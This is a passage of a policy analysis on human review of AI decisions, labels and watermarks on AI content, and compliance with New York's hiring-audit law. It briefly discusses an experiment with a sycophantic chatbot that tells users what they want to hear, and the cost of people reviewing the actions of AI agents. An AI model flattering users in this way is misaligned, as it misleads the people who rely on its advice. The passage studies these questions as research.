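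Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. It didn't help the professionals' results:

| Average result per chosen applicant | No AI | Fair AI | If they had followed the fair AI | Generic AI | If they had followed the generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (correct sums) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Lending (units paid back) | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 | 109.8 | 119.8 |

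The professionals without AI did no better than if they had picked at random, and AI advice didn't improve their choices. (The table probably flatters the AI, since it was grading the same 528 people whose results had trained it.)

A professional who always followed the AI would have picked the applicants it recommended most strongly 100 percent of the time. The professionals picked them 55 percent of the time, which removed about nine tenths of the AI's influence. But they discounted the useful part of the advice along with the discriminatory part, and enough bias remained to harm Italian applicants. The professionals reduced the AI's bias without detecting it, which is a different failure from the rubber-stamping that Article 14 warns about.

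The experiment differed from a real workplace in several ways. The stakes were a few euros, the task was adding numbers, and participants couldn't read a CV or phone a referee. The professionals also had advice while choosing, whereas many real reviewers check a decision the system has already made. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants questioned details of the set-up, such as which characteristics it included. They also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which suggests that working for a real employer could make reviewers either more or less careful.

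### Hiring with biased advice

In a large American experiment, people followed the AI much more often. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 528 people screened résumés alongside simulated language models. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that the candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men applying for 16 kinds of job, and that the researchers varied how biased the AI was. Participants showed no racial preference when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI was biased, they adopted its preferences and picked the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026), a later study of bias in language models.

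The equal qualifications probably explain part of the difference between 90 and 55 percent. When two candidates are equally good, their résumés give the reviewer no reason to disagree with the AI. Each choice is defensible by itself, so the discrimination exists only in the pattern across many choices.

A single reviewer will often miss that pattern. Suppose a tool prefers the white candidate in 70 percent of tied pairs, and a reviewer sees ten such pairs and suspects bias if at least eight go to the white candidate. The reviewer would catch the tool only 38 percent of the time, and would wrongly suspect an unbiased tool about 5 percent of the time. The bias audits that some laws require of hiring tools have the advantage of larger samples, and over a thousand pairs the bias would be unmistakable.

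The best evidence in favour of human review comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025 (Kaya works for the company). An AI lists 100 candidates for each vacancy, and the recruiter can use or skip the list before searching the CV database by hand. The researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men, so a ratio of 1 means that recruiters contacted women and men at equal rates.

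| How candidates were chosen | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no human review | 0.699 |
| Recruiters picking from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched by hand | 0.854 |

For the vacancies where recruiters used the list, the AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710. The recruiters' own picks from the list raised this to 0.791, so human review closed about 28 percent of the gap to parity. Most of the remaining improvement came from the manual searches that followed, which had a ratio of 0.876. A law that only required someone to approve or reject the AI's recommendations would not have covered these searches.

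The evidence that recruiters and AI together did better than recruiters alone is weaker. Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on how hard the vacancy looked, so the two groups of vacancies may differ in other ways. The gain is also small, at 0.041 when calculated from the averages, although the paper's text gives 0.063. Because the ratio counts everyone in the database, qualified or not, a figure below 1 doesn't by itself prove discrimination.

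It is also unclear how the recruiters corrected the imbalance, since Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters' scrutiny of candidates explains the correction. Among recruiters who skipped the list, the ratio was 0.687 for candidates whose entries they only saw and 0.813 for those they contacted.

### Risk scores and parole

Many of the older experiments concern criminal justice. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave online participants risk scores for criminal defendants. The participants predicted less accurately than the scores alone and were poor at judging how accurate the scores were. Using the scores also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

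People who can't tell when a score is wrong could be shown how it is biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 Americans who had no special expertise. Participants made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with both AI advice and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in an order that varied from person to person. The researchers simulated both the advice and the chart, and made the advice right exactly half the time.

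Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 percent, but the gap between a participant's accuracy on Black candidates and on white candidates shrank from 27 percentage points to 17 with the AI, and to 11 with the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer.

There is a simpler explanation. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. With 8 decisions, only four concern Black candidates and four concern white ones, so a single extra mistake in one group opens a gap of 25 points. Even someone with no bias at all will usually show a gap by luck, and the luck evens out as the decisions pile up. For a participant who is right 60 percent of the time regardless of race, the expected gaps are close to the ones in the experiment:

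| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Observed gap by race (points) | 27 | 17 | 11 |
| Gap expected from luck alone (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not matter. The match is too close for this conclusion to be convincing. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of decisions would be an inexpensive way to settle the question. Until then, the experiment is weak evidence that fairness explanations work.

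Its result on automation bias doesn't have this problem. Participants agreed with the AI 59 percent of the time without the chart and 57 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Even with the chart, they still gave some weight to advice that was no better than a coin toss. The chart also made the system harder to use, lowering its usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

### Are the participants the problem?

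One objection to these experiments is that online participants have little reason to decide carefully. Crowd workers paid a fixed sum per task earn more per hour by working quickly, and agreeing with the AI saves time. People whose jobs depend on the decision might behave differently.

Nine of the studies reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found automation bias, and four found little or none. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker in the studies where experts did realistic work, which included all four that found little or none.

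Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that motivation explains much of the pattern, but they didn't test this. The crowd workers also lacked expertise, and many of their tasks involved predicting the future, which is hard and may lead people to rely on the AI. Counting studies is also a crude method, because a small study of experts can miss a real effect.

The Joint Research Centre's result partly fits the objection. Its participants were professionals with money at stake, and they didn't defer to the AI, but they didn't review its advice well either. Motivated professionals may avoid blindly following an AI and still be unable to tell its good advice from its bad.

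Professionals do not always put in the effort either. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters showed signs of "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but with a better one they performed worse than inexperienced colleagues. If this holds more widely, reviewers will pay less attention as AI systems improve, and the remaining errors will be harder to catch.

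### Why good reviewers can make things worse

Even an attentive reviewer has to find a few bad outputs among many good ones. Suppose 2 percent of a system's outputs are bad, and a reviewer flags 70 percent of the bad ones and 10 percent of the good ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, 200 are bad, and the reviewer flags 140 of them. The other 9,800 are good, and the reviewer flags 980 of those. The share of flags that are right is

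140 / (140 + 980) = 0.125

or one in eight.

Whether this is good enough depends on what happens to flagged outputs. If they are only held back, as with a chatbot's draft replies to customers, 60 bad outputs remain among the 8,880 that go out. The error rate falls from 2 percent to about 0.7 percent, but 980 replies that were fine have to be rewritten.

If a flag reverses a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay someone a benefit, every wrong flag turns a correct decision into an error. The reviewer catches 140 of the system's 200 errors but misses 60 and adds 980 new ones, so the total rises to 1,040, about five times as many as with no review.

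Review would reduce errors here only if the reviewer flagged fewer than 1.4 percent of the good decisions. If a reversal requires two reviewers to agree, and each independently performs as above, they correct 98 bad decisions and wrongly reverse 98 good ones, so the total stays at 200 errors, the same as without review.

The single reviewer introduces seven errors for each one caught, which is worthwhile if the caught errors are more than seven times as harmful as the introduced ones. A missed tumour, for example, may well be that much worse than an unnecessary second scan.

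As an AI improves, the reviewer's job gets harder because a larger share of their flags are wrong. If only 0.2 percent of outputs are bad and the reviewer catches bad outputs and wrongly flags good ones at the same rates as before, 14 flags are right and 998 are wrong, so about one flag in 72 is right. A reviewer who is wrong that often may reasonably stop flagging outputs, and a manager who sees the figures may tell them to stop.

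### Conditions for useful review

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, calls oversight "effective" only if it has a real, positive effect on outcomes. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of the paper, lists several conditions, including the power to override the system without fear of repercussions, access to the necessary information, and an interface that reviewers can understand. The experiments suggest that these sensible conditions are not sufficient. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could override the AI freely and knew whether it was discriminatory, but still didn't treat bad advice differently from good.

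The professionals had no information that the AI lacked, and the researchers had deliberately given the AI nothing extra. A reviewer in that position can improve on the system only by weighing the same facts better, and computers are often good at weighing facts. Reviewers contribute more when they can interview the applicant, call a former employer or notice that a document belongs to somebody else.

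The timing of the advice also matters. In the research that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, people relied more on AI when they saw its recommendation first. Forming their own view first led to more appropriate reliance and more accurate decisions. This takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the work that the AI was supposed to save. An employer who bought the system to cut staff time has a reason to skip this step, and Jobindex already tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods.

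Reviewers also need feedback on their decisions. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they never learned whether they or the AI had been right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. At Jobindex, the ratio of women to men among candidates chosen by recruiters who used the AI's list rose over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers speculate that these recruiters may have gradually learned the list's strengths and weaknesses.

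The employer or agency that uses the system controls most of these conditions. The AI Act requires these users to assign oversight to competent people, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias falls on the supplier. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but it doesn't set the reviewer's workload or decide who gets promoted. The duty is also hard to enforce, because the right decision is often unknown, and without it nobody can prove that a reviewer relied too much on the system.

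Employers could partly solve this problem by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. They would also need to count the good decisions that reviewers overturn, because reviewers who catch many errors can still do a lot of damage this way.

None of these experiments asked people to approve the actions of an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps and may ask permission along the way. Human review looks less efficient for agents. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a person spends 20 seconds on each request and catches 70 percent of the harmful ones, they would spend about 79 hours checking for every harmful action caught, even if their attention never slipped. If the agent asked only before actions that are hard to undo, and one in 100 of those were harmful, the figure would fall to about 48 minutes, but nobody would check the agent's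 other actions for harm.

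## Experiments on labels and notices for AI content

Labels and notices depend on ordinary people instead of trained reviewers. Someone scrolling through social media may look at a post for only a few seconds, have no special knowledge, and have little at stake if they misjudge it.

### What the rules require

Article 50 of the AI Act is meant to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). The chatbot notice is meant to keep people from mistaking a machine for a person, and the deepfake label to keep viewers from mistaking a fabricated scene for a real one. The machine-readable marks let a platform detect an AI image even if the person posting it doesn't say where it came from.

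Wilson Sonsini lists two more duties. Businesses must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, and they must tell people when an AI system reads their emotions or categorises them by biometric data. The marking duty has only just taken full effect, because systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

Article 50 has a large gap on social media. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who post deepfakes in a purely personal capacity don't have to label them. Platforms come under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest ones to reduce systemic risks such as threats to elections. The Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but doesn't require them.

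China's rules, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other state bodies issued in 2025, bind platforms as well as AI suppliers. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes them as part of a larger campaign against harmful online content such as misinformation.

### Belief, sharing and persuasion

Telling people that a chatbot is an AI may change very little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Some saw no notice, some saw a banner saying the chatbot was an AI, and others saw a banner warning about sycophancy. The AI notice did not significantly change how people perceived the chatbot. The sycophancy warnings made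 it seem less objective, but had limited effect on how far people followed its advice.

Most participants probably realised they were talking to an AI even without a notice, so the experiment is little evidence about people who would otherwise take the chatbot for a human, the case the law is meant to address. It does suggest that a notice won't protect people from bad advice once they know it comes from an AI.

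For images, the wording of the label matters. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, distinguish "process-based" labels, which describe how the content was made, from "harm-based" labels, which warn that it may mislead. They ran two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. The posts they used contained AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading.

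In the first experiment, with 3,223 people, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a viewer from the 50th to the 44th percentile of the unlabelled group. A "manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and a "false" label by 0.23. These two labels also made people less willing to share the post, while the AI label had no significant effect on sharing. In the second experiment, a label with both messages (that the image was AI-generated and that it could mislead people) lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, but neither message increased the other's effect.

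Labels have been less effective at reducing persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI model and others that it was a human policy expert, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. More than nine in ten of those given an author label believed it.

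On average, the arguments raised support for the policies by 9.7 points out of 100. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0, so the label plausibly removed at most about a fifth of the arguments' effect. The label described the author as an "expert" AI, which may have helped keep the arguments persuasive, and few real labels are so favorable. The researchers also chose policies on which few people had firm views, so the result may not carry over to more familiar issues.

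In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave a nationally representative sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. When the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it, readers rated it 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less interested in the policy, but their support for it didn't change.

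A warning that a video is fake doesn't fully cancel its influence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which 175, 275 and 223 people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence. The confession still influenced viewers who had read a warning beforehand.

### Side effects

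*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" reduced people's belief in headlines and their willingness to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. Readers assumed that an AI had written the whole of the labeled articles without human supervision.

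Höltervennhoff and colleagues looked for effects on unlabelled posts too. They showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 simulated social media posts, half with AI-generated images and half with human-made ones. Half the claims in each group were true. One group of participants saw no labels, another saw labels on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. The researchers' statistical model implies roughly these changes for a typical participant and post when labels were in use:

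| Post | Change in correct judgements |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Up 3 percentage points |
| False claim, human-made image | Down 3 points |
| True claim, AI image | Down 5 points |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant change |

Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false, and a missing label as a sign that it was true. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though this decline was only just statistically significant. Their average score fell from 0.47 to 0.41 on a measure where guessing scores 0. For someone with no bias toward answering true or false, that is a drop from about 59 percent correct to 58 percent.

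The loss on true claims with AI images may not matter much yet. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found so few real examples of such posts that they had to rewrite the captions of false posts to make them true. The loss on false claims with human-made images is more worrying, because people have long spread misinformation by taking real photographs out of context.

Altay and Gilardi, however, found no such spillover for headlines, and *It Works When It Works* reports only limited evidence that labels make later unlabelled images seem more human-made. In its experiments on political images, people learned from the labels where an image came from, but the labels didn't change whether they thought it was true. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label on science posts made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible.

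Labels can also penalise people for being honest. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a series of 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI, even if they had already suspected it. Research at Copenhagen Business School, which Sørensen summarises, found that users engage less with posts labelled as AI-generated, especially emotional ones. People who make a living from social media therefore have a reason to leave the label off, since doing so gives them an advantage over honest competitors.

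### How often platforms apply labels

To test how often platforms label AI content, the online publication Indicator published 516 posts containing it on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in autumn 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues posted 17 files from ten tools, but tested YouTube with only the eight videos.

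| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% |

Labelling has probably improved, though the two tests used different files and the second was small. In September, 36 of 59 uploads across the four platforms got a label. Few of the failures were due to missing marks, since 15 of the 17 files contained machine-readable marks that the researchers could detect with free tools.

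These cases were also easy because nobody had tried to remove the marks. To study content that other people post, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts in late August and examined 500 closely. Among the posts found by searching for sensitive subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, they identified 43 deepfakes. Platform labels appeared on 14 of these, or 33 percent. The deepfakes across the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

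With only 43 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20 and 48 percent. The researchers counted a post as a deepfake only if they could see clear signs of fabrication, so they may have missed the most convincing ones. They collected the posts while older AI systems were still exempt from the marking duty, so the rate may rise.

### Multiplying the two

The overall benefit of labels is the share of posts that carry them times the effect of each label.

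In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 percent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 percent of the time when it didn't. Out of 1,000 people who each see one such post, about 179 would believe it without a label and 151 with one. If platforms label only 33 percent of the posts, the number of people who avoid a false belief is

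0.33 × 28 ≈ 9

which leaves 170 believers instead of 179, a reduction of about 5 percent. Perfect labelling would achieve 16 percent.

Even 5 percent may be too high, because participants in an experiment have the label in front of them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60 percent of AI labels on Instagram were directly visible, and users had to open the post's description to find the rest. If the same were true of the labels on these deepfakes and nobody opened the description, the benefit would fall to five or six people in 1,000.

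The side effects could cancel out this gain of nine. If labels lead an extra 3 percent of people to believe a false post with a human-made image, that is 30 extra believers in every 1,000, so one such post for every three AI fakes would be enough. But this assumes that the side effect stays as strong when platforms label only a third of the fakes. It may well be weaker, since users who rarely see labels have less reason to draw conclusions from a missing one.

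Harm-based labels appear to have a larger effect per post, but somebody has to check the claim first, because no mark in a file can show whether its caption is true. Software can apply an "AI-generated" label without this check by reading a mark in the file.

### Tracing and enforcement

Like disclosures that only experts read, marks on AI content can be useful even if ordinary users ignore them. A platform can use them to find AI content and remove it or show it to fewer people. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram did one or the other in 99.97 percent of the decisions about synthetic media that it reported to an EU database. The database doesn't show how often Instagram found the content through a mark.

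Marks can also help investigators trace a file to the tool that made it. One common standard, C2PA, attaches a cryptographically signed record that can include the tool, the author and the editing history. But a screenshot doesn't keep the record, and platforms often remove it. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts again, most of the original marks were gone, except for signals that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still detect.

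The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the European Commission has found no single technique for marking AI content that meets the AI Act's standards, so suppliers have to combine several. Outsiders also have difficulty checking for the marks. In August 2026, Indicator found public detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of those detectors. A careful propagandist can strip the marks or use a tool that never adds them, so tracing will work best against people who don't try to evade it.

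Enforcement against AI suppliers looks more promising. A regulator can generate a few hundred images with a company's tool and check them for marks, which makes violations easy to detect and prove. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a small version of this check with their 17 files. The two files without machine-readable signals both came from the AI company Luma and had only a visible watermark. The grace period for older systems was still running at the time, but a regulator could now repeat the check and act on the result.

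The duty to label deepfakes is much harder to enforce against the people who post them. A regulator would have to establish that the content is a deepfake, find out who runs the account, and show that they weren't posting in a purely personal capacity.

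## Compliance with audit and disclosure duties in hiring and government

Many of the AI Act's disclosure duties are only months old, but New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates hiring software, has applied to employers since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of Local Law 144's first months, describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

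### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's AI hiring law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates or assess staff for promotion. A tool counts only if it replaces or substantially assists human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to employers that rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other factors. A company that treats the tool's score as just another factor therefore doesn't have to comply, even if another company using the same software does.

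A covered employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex and race, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses. Each violation carries a penalty of $500 to $1,500 a day, but the law doesn't specify whether each tool, applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation.

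The law does not ban biased tools. An employer whose audit shows severe bias meets the law's audit duty once it posts the summary, though anti-discrimination laws still apply. The idea is that job seekers will avoid employers with bad results, and employers will then look for fairer tools.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines it as the rate at which a tool selects people from one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 30 percent of Black applicants and 45 percent of white applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is

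0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67

Under US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.80 is customarily a reason to investigate. To reach 0.80, this tool would have to advance 36 percent of Black applicants. The AI at the Danish job portal Jobindex would also fall below 0.80 for women.

When a tool gives each candidate a score instead of a yes or no, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells such audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose two groups of equal size each have half their members above the median, so the ratio of those shares is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of candidates, and that includes 15 percent of one group and 5 percent of the other, the ratio of their interview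 rates is 0.33.

### How many employers comply

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checks of the students' finds and emails to the employers, *Null Compliance* counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

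The students found no report for 95 percent of employers, but a missing report doesn't prove a violation. The employer may not use a tool that the law covers, or may have decided that its tool doesn't count. It may also have sent its notices by email, or put its report where the students didn't find it. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest were required to, which is the problem *Null Compliance* is named for.

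The problem leaves the compliance rate almost completely open. Of the 267 employers in the sample that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report. If all 14 were covered by the law, the compliance rate depends on how many others were too:

| Assumed share of employers with a covered tool | Employers bound by the law | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 52% |
| 25% | 67 | 21% |
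| 50% | 134 | 10% |
| 80% | 214 | 7% |

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

The notices seem to have been of little use to job seekers. Students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, and their searches often failed. None of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even a clear report would not let job seekers compare the hiring tool's bias with that of human recruiters, because no law requires employers to publish the recruiters' bias.

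### What the published audits leave out

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.80. But Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, and those in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit.

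These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the 386 ratios come from only 13 reports, about 30 per report. A tool that falls short on one ratio out of 30 still passes on 97 percent. If the nine low ratios were spread over nine reports, nine of the 13 published audits would contain a failure.

Selective publication probably matters as well. Suppose half of all audited tools have a low ratio in at least one category, and employers publish 80 percent of the clean audits but only 5 percent of the others. Then 94 percent of published audits will be clean. *Null Compliance* found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80 in two categories, though nobody outside the company knows why.

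The method can hide bias even if every employer publishes. The city's rules let employers pool their data with other employers that use the same supplier's model. In this invented example, 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants apply for each kind of job:

| Jobs | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50% | 35% | 1.00 |
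| Finance | 20% | 35% | 0.57 |
| Both together | 35% | 35% | 1.00 |

The pooled audit shows no racial disparity, although the tool puts Black applicants at a serious disadvantage in finance and white applicants at a disadvantage in warehouses.

Bommasani and Bana (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined the decisions of one supplier's software across many employers. The data covered 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, according to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. When the researchers looked at each position separately, 10.62 percent of positions had a statistically significant impact ratio below 0.80 for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. At the customary 5 percent significance level, chance would explain fewer than half of these low ratios. Dunham reports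 that about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward if the software had advanced Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group.

Audits can also leave people out. Auditors may exclude any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, since ratios for small groups are unreliable. The published reports omitted a fifth of their ratios for this reason, mostly ratios for indigenous groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors also can't use inferred data, so the analysis by race excludes applicants who don't state their race. The rules also don't settle whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. The results can differ, since recruiters at Jobindex closed part of the gap that their AI had opened.

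### How the city enforced the law

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and it relied mainly on complaints. The department received two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025 (Hoodline, 2026). Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and those who wanted to complain had trouble getting through. Auditors for the New York State Comptroller made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, according to their December 2025 review. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

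The department had also examined 32 companies with published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. These remain potential violations because the department declined to investigate all of them fully.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It had received two complaints, and its review missed most of the potential problems, so it would have seen little evidence either way. The 32 companies reviewed had all published something, so the review also couldn't show how many others should have.

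These figures give a rough idea of how well the law deterred violations. In the inspection condition, the expected penalty is p × d × F, where p is the chance of an inspection, d is the chance of detection and F is the fine. If all 17 potential violations were real and included the one the city found, d was 1/17, or about 6 percent. For a violation that lasts a year, F is at most 365 × $1,500, or $547,500.

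For a company on the city's list, p was 1, so the expected penalty for a flawed audit was

1 × 1/17 × $547,500 ≈ $32,000

A company that used a covered tool and published nothing wasn't on the list, so its main worry was a complaint. Suppose there were 1,000 such companies. Two complaints in two years give each company a 0.1 percent chance of facing one in a given year. Even if every complaint led to the full penalty, the expected loss would be

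0.001 × 1 × $547,500 ≈ $550

An independent audit almost certainly costs more than $550. The number of hidden companies is a guess, and several violations at once would raise both figures, but these uncertainties are unlikely to change the conclusion that publishing a flawed audit was riskier than publishing none.

The risk of lawsuits also discourages employers from publishing audit results. A published ratio below 0.80 can help a rejected applicant sue, and *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may advise employers to risk the city's fine rather than publish. The risk of a lawsuit has become more concrete since a federal judge ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* that a supplier of screening software can count as an employer under discrimination law. The plaintiff says that companies using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs.

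In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The commissioner also promised to continue an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's technology office could have helped assess the tools, but the Comptroller's auditors found that the department had seldom asked it to.

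### Enforcement in 2026 and newer laws

After the audit, the department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review published audits more closely and use the technology office more. It refused to look into why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. In terms of the inspection condition, the changes it accepted would mostly raise d for companies that publish audits and leave p very low for companies that don't. If d rose to one half, the expected penalty for a flawed audit would rise to about $274,000, while the expected penalty for publishing nothing would remain about $550.

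*Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's auditors disagreed, and the department's review of 32 companies suggests it can do at least some checking without a complaint.

A new commissioner, Sam Levine, has since taken a much harder line on companies in general. In May 2026 the department had an authorised staff of 561, its highest ever, but had filled only 409 of those posts. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the council about many actions, including $5 million recovered from three delivery apps and a $1.5 million settlement with Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees, but described none as a case under Local Law 144. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among his priorities and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools.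 Even if the city brings no cases, that advice could lead some employers to learn for the first time which of their tools the law covers.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes two newer state laws that take different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if they disclose its use. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions, but the state has postponed the detailed rules. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no audits. It lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test, whereas in New York a test result may help only the claimant.

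### Registers of government AI

Governments have imposed similar duties on themselves. American federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, and British government departments publish algorithmic transparency records. Canadian departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The department's answers determine which of four impact levels the system is assigned, and higher levels bring stricter rules, such as outside peer review or a final decision by a person.

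A count of entries in any of these registers, like the count of New York audits, doesn't show the rate of compliance because the total that should exist is unknown. By count alone, a department that registers 20 of its 40 systems looks more open than one that registers all 10 of its own.

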